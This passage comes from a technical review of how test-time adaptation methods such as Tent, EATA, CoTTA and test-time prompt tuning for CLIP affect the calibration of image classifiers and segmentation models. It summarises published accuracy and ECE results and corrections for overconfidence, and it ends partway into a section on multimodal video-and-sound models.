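Now suppose the scales start reversed, so that grain decides the answer. The gradient then strengthens the grain channel and weakens the useful one. The model becomes more confident, but it is right on only half the vehicles, no better than guessing. Whether entropy minimisation improves the features depends on what the model relied on before adaptation.

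Wang and colleagues found signs of real improvement in the features. BN adaptation brought the features of corrupted images closer to those of clean images, while Tent moved them further from the clean-image features and closer to those of a model adapted with the true labels.

Some of the evidence that logits also grow predates Tent. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) trained a small network with entropy minimisation on a toy dataset of two interleaved crescents. After 1,000 steps the network was extremely confident at every point, but its decision boundary wound between individual points instead of separating the crescents. The paper attributes this to the network simply increasing the size of its logits.

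Researchers disagree about whether minimising entropy makes the logits grow during TTA. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, argue that in most TTA settings it does not, because the final layer stays fixed. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, measured the logits while Tent updated only the normalisation layers, and found that their overall size grew rapidly. In one run with a vision transformer on brightened images, Tent drove the entropy towards zero but did not improve accuracy over the first 250 batches.

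The measurement is more convincing than the argument, and there is a simple reason to expect the measured result. If the scales and shifts of the layer that feeds the classifier all double, that layer's outputs double. Because the classifier weights are fixed, the logits also double, apart from any constant offset. In the vehicle recogniser, this would turn a logit gap of 2.9 into 5.8. BN adaptation usually has the opposite effect and softens predictions. Tent has both effects, so its net effect on calibration depends on which is larger. Chen and colleagues measured networks with group or layer normalisation, but the same reasoning applies to batch normalisation.

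Real updates do not scale all the logits evenly, so they can also change predictions. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing entropy with an objective that rewarded only larger logits, and accuracy fell to zero in all their models. They explain that a step that enlarges the logits of one image also changes the parameters used to classify every other image. *COME* (2024) warns that plain entropy minimisation ends up giving one class very high probability, and it keeps the size of the logits constant to prevent this.

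Tent also has no outside check on its updates, because it derives each one from the probabilities of the model it has already updated. If one update enlarges the logits, the next batch starts with higher confidence, and the gradient still pushes confidence up. For a detection at 0.73, this push grows stronger until confidence reaches about 0.82, then weakens. It never stops, since entropy reaches zero only with infinitely large logits. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise and found that its calibration error kept rising as the updates accumulated, although the noise never changed.

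### Does adaptation need correct predictions?

If Tent works because confident predictions tend to be right, it should learn mostly from the images that the model already classifies correctly. Press and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise at severity 3. They split the images into an adaptation set and a holdout set, removed from the adaptation set every image that the model initially got right, and ran Tent for 1,000 iterations. In stricter versions, they also removed images whose true class was among the model's top few guesses.

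| Images removed before adaptation | Gain in holdout accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 points |
| Initially classified correctly | 10.50 points |
| True class among the model's top ten guesses | 7.88 points |

The correctly classified images made up 45% of the set and had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set. Removing them reduced the gain by only about 15%. Removing low-entropy images instead of correctly classified ones gave similar results.

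Press and colleagues conclude that the original intuition is "only partly true". They argue that entropy minimisation pulls the features of similar images into tighter clusters, which helps as long as the clusters stay near those of the training data. Across three corruption benchmarks, they found that the features became better clustered in more than 98% of cases, and that early in adaptation better clustering correlated with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.70).

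One limitation is that the images were selected by the model's initial predictions, so its predictions on some of the remaining images may have become correct during the run, and those images may have helped from then on. The main experiment also covers only one corruption, at moderate severity.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test under harsher conditions and got a much worse result. They used five networks on ImageNet-C at severity 5 and let Tent adapt to one image at a time, using only images that the unadapted model had misclassified. Average accuracy on the full dataset was 21.7%, compared with 29.0% without adaptation and about 33% when Tent adapted to all the images. (In the run with all images, the figures for one network duplicate another network's unadapted results, apparently a copying error, but the average is 33.0% without that network.)

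Results vary widely around the averages. One vision transformer improved on blurred images from 28.4% to 42.9% even though it adapted only to its own mistakes, but on noisy images it fell from 8.1% to 0.2%. A poor starting point might explain the drop on noisy images, but not why a network with group normalisation fell from 47.7% to 16.8% on weather corruptions. The two studies differ in severity, number of images per update and type of network, so their results don't show which of these matters most. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) also notes the finding behind EATA, a successor to Tent, that adapting to high-entropy images can hurt performance.

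Low entropy is a reasonable guide to which of a fixed model's predictions to trust, but that does not explain well why minimising entropy raises accuracy. Tent can improve a model using images the model gets wrong, while also raising its confidence in those wrong answers. A rise in average confidence during adaptation is therefore weak evidence that accuracy has risen.

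## How large is the effect, and are adapted models always overconfident?

On heavily corrupted images, Tent usually leaves a network better calibrated than the source model but worse calibrated than BN adaptation alone. Whether adaptation harms calibration therefore depends on the baseline. Among entropy-based methods, ECE ranges from under 4% to over 35%. Most adapted models in these tests are overconfident, but some are underconfident.

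### Tent against two baselines

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares seven adaptation methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5. It tests them on ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, and a vision transformer (ViT), which uses layer normalisation. The figures below are averages over the 15 corruptions.

| Method | Protocol | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ECE | ViT accuracy | ViT ECE |
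|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | no adaptation | 17.88% | 12.64% | 39.84% | 7.48% |
| BN adaptation | no training | 33.70% | 2.72% | – | – |
| Tent | single condition | 43.11% | 8.46% | 53.92% | 8.78% |
| MEMO | episodic | 23.09% | 19.47% | 45.60% | 35.63% |
| CoTTA | continual | 38.80% | 29.25% | 50.51% | 27.59% |
| SAR | continual | 43.96% | 10.29% | 58.15% | 9.30% |
| EATA | continual | 48.36% | 14.28% | 62.57% | 14.63% |
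| EATA-C | continual | 49.48% | 5.74% | 66.65% | 5.14% |

MEMO makes many altered copies of one image and trains the model to make its average prediction across them more certain. CoTTA trains the model to match predictions made with a slowly updated average of its own weights. SAR and EATA are variants of Tent that skip high-entropy images, and EATA also penalises changes to weights that matter for the original data. EATA-C, the paper's own proposal, replaces most of the entropy objective with one that does not always reward higher confidence.

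Tent more than doubles the source ResNet-50's accuracy and cuts its ECE by a third, but compared with BN adaptation, it adds 9.4 points of accuracy and triples ECE. The comparison with BN adaptation shows the effect of entropy minimisation more directly, because Tent combines the two. The transformer has no stored batch statistics to recompute, so the source model is the only baseline. Tent raises the transformer's accuracy by 14 points and its ECE slightly.

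If the ResNet-50 is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence under Tent is about 51.6%. An operator relying on these confidences would expect 48 errors per 100 images but get 57. The expected and actual counts would be 69 and 82 for the source model, and 64 and 66 for BN adaptation.

The effect varies widely between corruptions. Tent had a lower ECE than the source ResNet-50 on 11 of the 15, but it raised ECE from 1.8% to 12.6% on defocus blur and from 6.7% to 21.9% on low-contrast images. Accuracy improved a lot in both cases (from 5.3% to 30.0% on low contrast), so calibration can get much worse even as accuracy improves. Tent also had a lower ECE than BN adaptation on four corruptions: fog, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Perhaps BN adaptation had left the network slightly underconfident there, and Tent corrected this by raising confidence. Tan and colleagues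 do not publish the average confidences that would settle this.

### Resets change the ranking

Tan and colleagues reset Tent after each corruption because without resets its accuracy fell to 0% after the first three corruption types. SAR, EATA and CoTTA never reset. Tent's average ECE of 8.46% and SAR's 10.29% therefore don't show which method is better calibrated under equal conditions.

The results on Gaussian noise are a fairer comparison because it comes first in the sequence, so every method starts from the source model. On the ResNet-50, Tent reached 28.0% accuracy with an ECE of 11.7%, and SAR reached 29.6% with an ECE of 3.7%, the opposite order to the averages. EATA reached 35.6% with an ECE of 10.5%. Tan and colleagues cite the Gaussian-noise figures as evidence that filtering out unreliable images gives EATA better calibration than Tent. However, Tent with resets had a lower ECE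 than EATA on 13 of the other 14 corruptions. The filter may well improve calibration, but continual running seems to worsen it by more.

The harm from continual running is clearest with CoTTA, whose ECE on the ResNet-50 rose from 3.6% on the first corruption to 17.4% on the second and 35.9% on the last.

MEMO is the worst-calibrated method on the transformer, even though it resets after every image. On Gaussian noise, the ResNet-50 with MEMO had 6.8% accuracy and 24.1% ECE. A model with 6.8% accuracy can't be underconfident by 24 points, so most of that error must be overconfidence. This is probably because MEMO's training step makes the model more certain about the image it is classifying. Frequent resets remove one source of miscalibration, but entropy training can still make the model overconfident.

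### Splitting ECE into overconfidence and underconfidence

A paper that publishes average confidence as well as accuracy and ECE allows a more exact answer about direction. Let $O$ be the part of ECE from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and $U$ the part from bins where it falls short. ECE adds the two parts, and the difference between average confidence and accuracy subtracts them:

$$\text{ECE} = O + U, \qquad \overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc} = O - U$$

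so that

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{ECE} - (\overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc})\bigr)$$

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, publish all three numbers for several existing methods, as baselines for their own way of reweighting the entropy loss. On ImageNet-C at severity 5 with a ResNet-50, they found:

| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Underconfident part $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
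| Source model | 17.9% | 33.2% | 15.4% | 0.0 |
| Tent | 36.6% | 40.9% | 4.8% | 0.3 |
| SAR | 36.7% | 39.4% | 3.6% | 0.5 |
| EATA | 40.0% | 45.1% | 5.5% | 0.2 |
| ROID | 44.9% | 52.3% | 7.6% | 0.1 |

All five models are overconfident, and almost none of their calibration error comes from underconfidence. ROID, which averages weights and encourages a varied mix of predicted classes, is the most accurate method but has the highest ECE of the four adapted models. It still has the best NLL, 2.65 compared with 3.25 for Tent, because its extra correct answers more than make up for its excess confidence. The choice of method therefore depends on whether they are ranked by ECE or NLL.

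On CIFAR-100-C with a different network, Tent lowered ECE from 21.1% to 6.9%. Average confidence was 74.6% both before and after adaptation, so the whole improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 53.6% to 67.8%. BN adaptation normally lowers confidence, so the entropy updates probably raised it back to its original level.

A modest ECE can matter a lot for a model that is usually right. Kim and colleagues also ran Tent on four CIFAR-10-C corruptions (Gaussian noise, snow, fog and pixelation) and measured 87.8% accuracy, 94.1% average confidence and 6.3% ECE. The accuracy is close to that of the invented vehicle recogniser. At these rates, an operator relying on the model's confidence would expect 59 errors in 1,000 detections, but there would be 122.

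### Adapted models that are underconfident

Kim and colleagues adapted two networks with Tent on the fog images of ImageNet-C. ResNet-34's confidence stayed above its accuracy, as expected, while EfficientNet-B0's confidence stayed below its accuracy throughout the stream. Tent pushes confidence up, which should have moved EfficientNet-B0 towards calibration, but the gap didn't close.

Kim and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two networks. EfficientNet-B0 may have started with low confidence that BN adaptation lowered further, with entropy updates too weak to raise it enough. When a model hands low-confidence cases to a person, this underconfidence gives the person extra work.

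Two methods that train on soft targets instead of pure entropy, CoTTA and PETAL, were also underconfident on CIFAR-100-C. CoTTA had 64.2% accuracy, 61.7% average confidence and an ECE of 5.3%. By the formula above, underconfidence accounts for 3.9 points of the ECE and overconfidence for 1.4. PETAL, which adds a probabilistic penalty to a similar scheme, had 62.3% accuracy, 58.2% confidence and an ECE of 5.8%. Training a model to match an averaged copy of itself doesn't necessarily raise its confidence, so the direction of the calibration error seems to depend on the training objective as well as the network.

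This makes CoTTA's ECE of 29.25% on ImageNet-C hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues describe it as severe overconfidence. If the ResNet-50 was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 68% at an accuracy of 39%. The low-contrast images offer a partial check. Accuracy and ECE were both 36.0% on these images, so pure underconfidence would mean an average confidence of about zero, but the top class among 1,000 always has a probability of at least 0.1%. For the transformer, the same reasoning gives an average confidence of 28.5% on the brightness images and 0.2% on the low-contrast images that follow, which is an implausible drop. Overconfidence is therefore more likely, although a mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence remains possible.

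Tan and colleagues also tested CoTTA on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, starting from the source model. The adapted ResNet-50's ECE was 15.8%, slightly below the source model's 17.7%. So CoTTA isn't badly calibrated on every dataset, and the long run without a reset probably caused much of its miscalibration on ImageNet-C.

Researchers had blamed entropy training for poor calibration before these measurements. In *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared their method, AdaContrast, with SHOT, an earlier method that combines entropy minimisation with pseudo-labels. AdaContrast also uses pseudo-labels, but makes them more reliable by averaging the predictions for similar images, and trains the features on a separate task that needs no labels. The researchers found AdaContrast better calibrated and argued that directly optimising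 entropy disrupts calibration.

This result compares two adapted models, so it can't show whether either one was better calibrated than the source model. The setting also differs in that the source model was trained with label smoothing, following SHOT. Label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct class to about 0.9 instead of 1, so the model tends to start with lower confidence and has more room before further training makes it overconfident.

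### More updates, more confidence

Kim and colleagues doubled Tent's loss to test the effect of a stronger entropy objective. With a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-C, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.6%, but average confidence rose more, from 40.5% to 43.9%. ECE rose from 6.4% to 7.3%, a change several times larger than the variation between their three runs. With the optimiser they used (stochastic gradient descent without weight decay), doubling the loss is equivalent to doubling the learning rate. The learning rate therefore affects calibration as well as accuracy, and a deployed system has no labels for tuning it.

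Stream length has a similar effect. Both groups ran Tent on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 in batches of 64, but Tan and colleagues used 50,000 images per corruption (about 781 updates), while Kim and colleagues used 10,000 (about 156 updates) for their main comparison. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues had images arrive at a fixed rate, so Tent had to skip updates when it couldn't keep up.

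| ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, severity 5 | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| BN adaptation only (Tan and colleagues) | 33.7% | 2.7% |
| Tent, 10,000 images per corruption (Kim and colleagues) | 36.6% | 4.8% |
| Tent, skipping updates when short of time (Kim and colleagues) | 39.0% | 5.7% |
| Tent, updating on every batch in that experiment (Kim and colleagues) | 42.7% | 9.4% |
| Tent, 50,000 images per corruption (Tan and colleagues) | 43.1% | 8.5% |

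The comparison between papers is only approximate because their source weights differ, but the more accurate runs generally have higher ECE. In the fixed-rate experiment, updating on every batch raised average confidence by 7.6 points and accuracy by only 3.7. NLL still improved, from 3.09 to 2.91. The extra updates are therefore better by NLL, but an operator with a fixed hand-off threshold might not prefer them.

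The same trend appears within a single stream. Tent's calibration error kept rising in the Gaussian-noise run of *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, and the final model's was three times the first model's. The paper concludes that entropy minimisation "systematically drives models toward overconfidence". The trend is convincing, but the conclusion is too broad if it means the adapted model always ends up overconfident, because a model whose confidence starts well below its accuracy can become more confident and still be underconfident.

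Tan and colleagues saw something similar with a transformer. They adapted it on 80% of the Gaussian-noise images and measured it on the other 20% every 75 batches. Once Tent had converged, accuracy and calibration quickly worsened. With some combinations of learning rate and number of steps per batch, accuracy fell as low as 1%. This may also explain why Gaussian noise was Tent's worst case on the transformer, with an ECE of 24.1% compared with 14.2% for the source model. Stopping adaptation at the right moment would avoid most of this, but that moment is difficult to find without labels.

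### Right and wrong answers at higher severity

The study that found the threefold rise also tested Tent on all 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions at each severity. ECE, computed separately for correct and incorrect predictions, rose steadily with severity in both groups.

ECE computed separately on correct and incorrect predictions doesn't directly measure miscalibration. Among correct predictions, accuracy is 100% in every bin, so ECE is one minus the average confidence. Among incorrect predictions, accuracy is zero, so ECE is the average confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a positive value on both.

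As severity rose, Tent's average confidence in its correct answers fell and its average confidence in its mistakes rose. Confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones less well, which makes any hand-off threshold less useful. Temperature scaling can't fully repair this, because it never changes how predictions rank by confidence in a two-class problem and changes the ranking only to a limited extent with more classes.

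### Why published figures disagree

Source models with the same accuracy can differ in calibration. Tan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both report an accuracy of 17.9% for an unadapted ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, but ECEs of 12.64% and 15.35%. The number of bins can't explain this, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, whatever the bins, and that difference was 15.3 points for Kim and colleagues. Their network must have been more confident than the one Tan and colleagues trained, which used a regularisation method called stochastic depth.

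In the same paper's comparison with methods for estimating uncertainty, Kim and colleagues report an accuracy of 20.8% and an ECE of only 5.8% for an unadapted ResNet-50. Tent's ECE of 9.4% in the fixed-rate experiment is a large improvement over a baseline of 15.4%, but it would be worse than a baseline of 5.8%. A claim that adaptation "improves calibration" therefore means little without the source model's ECE on the same images.

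The architecture matters too. On the snow images of ImageNet-C, Kim and colleagues ran Tent on four networks with batch normalisation:

| Network | Source ECE | Tent accuracy | Tent average confidence | Tent ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 39.6% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 22.8% | 44.8% | 48.2% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.7% | 37.5% | 43.0% | 5.5% |
| VGG-19 | 23.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% | 11.2% |

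The source models were about equally miscalibrated, but Tent left VGG-19, an older design, with nearly three times the ECE of ResNet-50. Although these are single runs on one corruption, they suggest that a result from one network does not reliably predict the result for another, even with the same method and images.

The size of the effect also depends on the kind of shift. On ImageNet-R, BN adaptation lowered the ResNet-50's ECE from 17.7% to 13.4%, and Tent's entropy updates raised it back to 17.8%. Tent was 4.3 points more accurate than the source model but no better calibrated. On ImageNet-Sketch, Kim and colleagues found that Tent lowered ECE from 22.4% to 16.9%, which is still several times its typical value on ImageNet-C. A change of artistic style differs from the effect of a dusty lens, but these datasets contain real images rather than algorithmically corrupted ones, and the calibration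 gains on them are much smaller than on ImageNet-C.

Researchers compute ECE in different ways. Kim and colleagues use ten equal bins, so on ImageNet every prediction with a confidence below 10% falls into one bin, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. For their main results, the researchers who found the threefold rise compute ECE within each test batch and then average over the batches. Each bin contains only a few images, so chance alone produces a gap between confidence and accuracy. With batches of 64, the original version of the invented recogniser would have a measured ECE of about 4%, although its true ECE is 0. Sampling error of that size would hide the 2.7% that BN adaptation achieved on ImageNet-C, but would hardly change an ECE of 30%.

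## Does the effect carry over to vision-language models, segmentation, detection and other sensors?

The effect carries over to vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. These models start out well calibrated, so adaptation usually makes their calibration worse even as it improves their accuracy. Two studies adapted segmentation and audio-visual models on other benchmarks but measured only accuracy there, not calibration. They found large gains in accuracy and one near-total failure.

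### How test-time prompt tuning works

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a truck". The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector $t_k$ of length 1, and the image encoder turns the image into a vector $v$ of length 1. The logit for class $k$ is their cosine similarity divided by 0.01:

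$$z_k = \frac{v^{\top} t_k}{0.01}$$

This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. The small divisor makes confidence very sensitive to small changes in the vectors. With two classes, similarities of 0.26 and 0.25 give a logit gap of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.73. Raising the larger similarity to 0.279 increases the confidence to 0.95.

Shu and colleagues introduced test-time prompt tuning (TPT) in 2022. It adapts to one image at a time:

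1. TPT makes 63 randomly altered copies of the image.
2. CLIP classifies all 64 versions, and TPT keeps the tenth with the lowest entropy, which is six versions.
3. TPT averages the probabilities of those six.
4. It takes one gradient step that lowers the entropy of this average. The step changes only the vectors that stand for the prompt's words ("a photo of a").
5. CLIP classifies the original image with the new prompt, and TPT then discards the change.

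TPT works much like MEMO, but it drops the uncertain copies of the image and trains only the prompt. This changes the text vectors of all the classes and leaves the image's vector the same.

### Zero-shot CLIP is a hard baseline to beat

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, measured zero-shot CLIP with a vision transformer on 11 datasets, including ImageNet, textures, aircraft and satellite images. Accuracy averaged 64.0% and ECE 4.3%. On four ImageNet variants (ImageNet-A, ImageNet-v2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch), the averages were 57.2% and 5.0%. CLIP is probably well calibrated partly because it learned the 0.01 divisor for its similarity scores in pre-training, with a loss that penalizes confident mismatches between images and captions. Calibration varied by dataset, though, with an ECE of 2.0% on ImageNet but above 8% on textures and on ImageNet-A.

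In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted the same kind of model with five methods. The figures are averages over the four ImageNet variants.

| Method | What it adapts | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 57.2% | 5.0% |
| TPT | the text prompt | 59.8% | 12.1% |
| TDA | a store of features from earlier test images | 58.5% | 10.9% |
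| TPS | one reference vector per class | 63.2% | 28.5% |
| DPE | reference vectors from both text and images | 63.9% | 22.4% |
| DLAE | the logits | 64.1% | 21.5% |

Every method raised accuracy and at least doubled ECE. If DPE was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 86%. An operator relying on that would expect 14 errors per 100 images and get 36. For zero-shot CLIP, which is less accurate, the same calculation gives 38 expected errors against 43 actual ones, so its confidence gives the operator a much better idea of how often it is wrong.

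On ImageNet-C, Tent improved the ResNet-50's calibration over the source model because BN adaptation removed much of its overconfidence. CLIP's vision transformer has no stored batch statistics to correct, and it was already roughly calibrated before adaptation.

The TPT result looks solid because three groups measured nearly the same ECE on the four variants. Liang and colleagues measured 11.9%, Jiang and colleagues measured 12.1%, and Choi, Jang and colleagues measured 12.0% in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026).

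### Confidence rises where the answer stays the same

To separate changes in confidence from changes in accuracy, Jiang and colleagues looked only at ImageNet-A images for which the adapted model and zero-shot CLIP predicted the same class. Both models have the same accuracy on these images, so higher accuracy can't justify a rise in confidence.

| Method | Share of images with the same prediction | Rise in average confidence | Rise in ECE |
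|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.9% | 12.9 points | 10.5 points |
| TDA | 89.9% | 8.8 points | 8.6 points |
| TPS | 65.9% | 29.7 points | 20.3 points |
| DPE | 61.2% | 29.5 points | 19.2 points |

Splitting ECE into overconfident and underconfident parts, as with the corrupted-image classifiers, shows how much of the added confidence was useful. TPT removed about 1.2 points of underconfidence and added 11.7 points of overconfidence, while DPE removed 5.2 and added 24.3. Most of the added confidence was therefore harmful.

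The sharpening helped overall on one dataset, Caltech101, which contains photographs of everyday objects. Zero-shot CLIP is underconfident there, with an accuracy of 93.3% and an ECE of 5.1%. DPE raised both accuracy and confidence, and ECE fell to 1.7%.

Entropy training can't be the whole explanation, because TDA doesn't train on entropy. It stores features of earlier test images with their predicted labels and uses them to adjust later predictions, which may enlarge the logits directly. Across methods and datasets, Jiang and colleagues found that larger drops in entropy relative to zero-shot CLIP were associated with larger increases in ECE. They found no consistent relationship among images whose entropy did not fall.

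### Spreading out the text vectors

In 2024, Yoon and colleagues proposed the first widely used remedy, C-TPT. They had noticed that well-calibrated prompts tend to place the text vectors of different classes further apart, so C-TPT keeps TPT's entropy loss and adds a term that pushes the class vectors away from their common centre. Later methods spread the vectors differently. O-TPT (2025) pushes them towards right angles to each other, A-TPT (2026) maximises the angles between them, and SoC (2026) separates them while preserving similarities in meaning.

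Liang and colleagues compared these methods on the four ImageNet variants:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.2% | 5.0% |
| TPT | 60.7% | 11.9% |
| C-TPT | 59.3% | 6.7% |
| O-TPT | 57.5% | 5.0% |
| A-TPT | 58.2% | 4.3% |
| SoC | 58.1% | 4.9% |

These methods improve calibration mainly by undoing the adaptation. O-TPT keeps only 0.3 of the 3.5 points of accuracy that TPT gained, and its ECE is the same as that of zero-shot CLIP. Skipping adaptation gives nearly the same result without encoding 64 versions of each image.

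It isn't clear that the spreading itself causes the better calibration. On a texture dataset, Choi and colleagues measured a spread of 0.32 and an ECE of 21.2% for TPT, and a spread of 0.47 and an ECE of 7.9% for O-TPT. Their own method reached a spread of 0.50 and an ECE of 5.7% without any term that rewards spreading. Calibration improves with spread across these three points from one dataset, but a less aggressive update could explain both equally well.

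### Replacing the entropy objective

Choi and colleagues argue that C-TPT and its successors don't fix the cause of miscalibration, because they keep the entropy loss. They say this loss makes predictions more confident whether or not they are right. In their test, TPT-style training lowered entropy by an average of 0.50 on correct predictions and 0.44 on incorrect ones. They also object that the loss is applied to altered copies of the image, whereas the final answer comes from the original. After adaptation, the class favoured by the copies differed from the class predicted for the original in 20.9% of cases.

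Their replacement pulls the prediction for the original image, $p$, towards the average prediction for the copies, $q$:

$$\mathcal{L} = H(q, p) - H(q) = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Here $H(q, p)$ is the cross-entropy and $H(q)$ is the entropy of the average. The loss is zero whenever the two predictions agree, even if both are uncertain, whereas entropy is zero only when the model is completely certain.

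Before averaging, Choi and colleagues also give each copy its own temperature, which falls linearly from 10 to 0.1 as the copy's confidence rises from 0 to 1. A copy at 50% confidence gets a temperature of about 5, which flattens its probabilities heavily. Only copies above about 91% confidence get a temperature below 1, which sharpens their probabilities.

On ten fine-grained datasets, the method had an average ECE of 3.7%, compared with 11.7% for TPT and 4.7% for the source model, zero-shot CLIP. Its accuracy was 65.7%, higher than both TPT's 64.6% and zero-shot CLIP's. On the ImageNet variants, its ECE was 3.6% and its accuracy was 59.6%, slightly below TPT's 60.0%. The disagreement between the copies and the original fell to 4.2%.

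An experiment that added the components one at a time gives a more modest view of the new loss:

| Components | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.5% | 9.8% |
| Temperatures only | 64.8% | 8.7% |
| New loss only | 65.0% | 6.2% |
| Both | 65.7% | 3.7% |

The new loss alone reduced ECE by 3.6 points but left the model worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP. This supports the claim that the entropy objective is a major cause of TPT's miscalibration. It doesn't show that replacing the objective is enough, because the best result also depends on a strong softening step with hand-picked limits.

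For a system that hands cases to a person, the most useful figures are the average confidence of right answers and that of wrong answers. On the texture dataset, entropy training with TPT gave wrong answers an average confidence of 0.61. If TPT was overconfident in every bin, its right answers averaged about 0.76, a difference of only 0.15. With the method of Choi and colleagues, wrong answers averaged 0.36 and right ones 0.73, a difference of 0.37, so a confidence threshold can separate them far more easily. These figures come from one dataset, on which the model is right less than half the time, so they may overstate the benefit on easier tasks.

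### Correcting the temperature afterwards

Another approach leaves the adaptation unchanged and corrects its output. In a crude first experiment, Liang and colleagues kept the class that TPT predicted but reported zero-shot CLIP's confidence for the same image. This alone gave a lower ECE than C-TPT, but the output was no longer a consistent set of probabilities because the classes and confidences came from different models.

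Their method, CoTS, therefore finds a temperature $\tau$ for each image that brings TPT's confidence close to that of zero-shot CLIP:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau} \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}\Bigl(\max_k p^{\text{TPT}}_k(x_i;\tau) - \max_k p^{\text{ZS}}_k(x_i)\Bigr)^2$$

The set $\Omega$ contains the six altered copies on which the adapted model is most certain. In a two-class case where TPT's confidence is 0.95 and zero-shot CLIP's is 0.73, the temperature is about 3. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy on the ImageNet variants stays at 60.7%, while ECE falls from 11.9% to 5.3%.

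An extended version, E-CoTS, also averages the predictions for the original image with those for the copies. Liang and colleagues report that it cut ECE from 11.90% to 5.38% and raised accuracy from 60.74% to 62.95%. The temperature correction accounts for the better calibration and the averaging for the higher accuracy, but averaging without the correction can make calibration worse.

ZAEC, a method by Jiang and colleagues, uses entropy as the reference instead of confidence. If adaptation has lowered the entropy of an image's prediction below its zero-shot value, ZAEC applies the smallest temperature that restores that value, and it leaves all other predictions alone. Across the five adaptation methods, average ECE on the ImageNet variants ranged from 10.9% to 28.5% without correction, from 5.6% to 8.2% with ZAEC, and from 9.3% to 25.1% with SaLS, an earlier correction that only matches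 the distance between the largest and smallest logits.

CoTS and ZAEC both use zero-shot CLIP's confidence as the standard, so they bring back underconfidence where CLIP starts out underconfident. On Caltech101, ZAEC raised DPE's ECE from 1.7% to 5.4%, and CoTS raised TPT's from 4.4% to 6.1%. The standard also fits best when adaptation barely changes accuracy. If adaptation corrected many wrong answers, zero-shot confidence would be too low for the new answers.

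A lower ECE also doesn't establish that a hand-off threshold works better. Jiang and colleagues report small improvements in NLL on ImageNet and its four variants, from 1.67 to 1.60 for TPT and from 1.65 to 1.61 for TDA. These benchmarks don't include images with added fog, sensor noise or blur, so they provide little evidence about whether zero-shot CLIP would remain a good standard on a dusty camera.

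### Segmentation of driving scenes in bad weather

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. It is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels where the prediction and the ground truth both have that class, divided by the number where at least one of them does. The results are then averaged over classes. The score does not take the model's confidence into account.

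Tan and colleagues tested adaptation on ACDC, a set of street scenes in fog, darkness, rain and snow. Their model was trained on Cityscapes, which has street scenes in good conditions. It processed 400 unlabelled images from each condition in turn and repeated the cycle ten times without being reset. The table gives mIoU averaged over the four conditions.

| Method | First round | Tenth round | All rounds |
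|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| BN adaptation | 52.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Tent | 56.6% | 48.6% | 52.7% |
| CoTTA | 58.5% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| EATA | 56.9% | 56.2% | 57.0% |
| EATA-C | 59.9% | 62.3% | 61.6% |

BN adaptation and Tent both ended up worse than the unadapted source model. Tent started level with it but declined steadily, and at night its score fell from 40.2% to 30.4%. EATA-C improved as adaptation continued. Tent had clearly outperformed the source model on the corrupted ImageNet images, so a method's accuracy on that benchmark is a poor guide to its value on this one.

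Tan and colleagues measured ECE on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R but report only mIoU for ACDC. We can't infer EATA-C's ECE on ACDC from its good calibration on ImageNet-C, because they switched off one part of the method for segmentation. That part raises or lowers confidence depending on whether the full network and a reduced version of it agree. In tests on the vision transformer, adding it to the consistency loss cut ECE from 3.3% to 2.5%. They left it out of segmentation because some classes cover far more pixels than others.

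That imbalance would also make calibration harder to measure here. An ECE computed over all pixels would mostly reflect road, buildings and sky, so a model could score well and still be badly overconfident about the few pixels that show a person.

### Video and sound with one damaged input

Many vehicles combine several sensors, and poor conditions rarely affect them all equally. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Probabilistic Gaussian Calibration*, give the example of wet ground, which mainly disturbs lidar (laser ranging), and darkness, which mainly disturbs cameras. Their experiments instead use a model that recognises actions and events from video and sound. They corrupted either the pictures (in 15 ways) or the sound (in six) and left the other input clean. The table shows accuracy on Kinetics50-C, which has 50 classes of human action, and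 VGGSound-C, which has 309 classes of audio-visual event.

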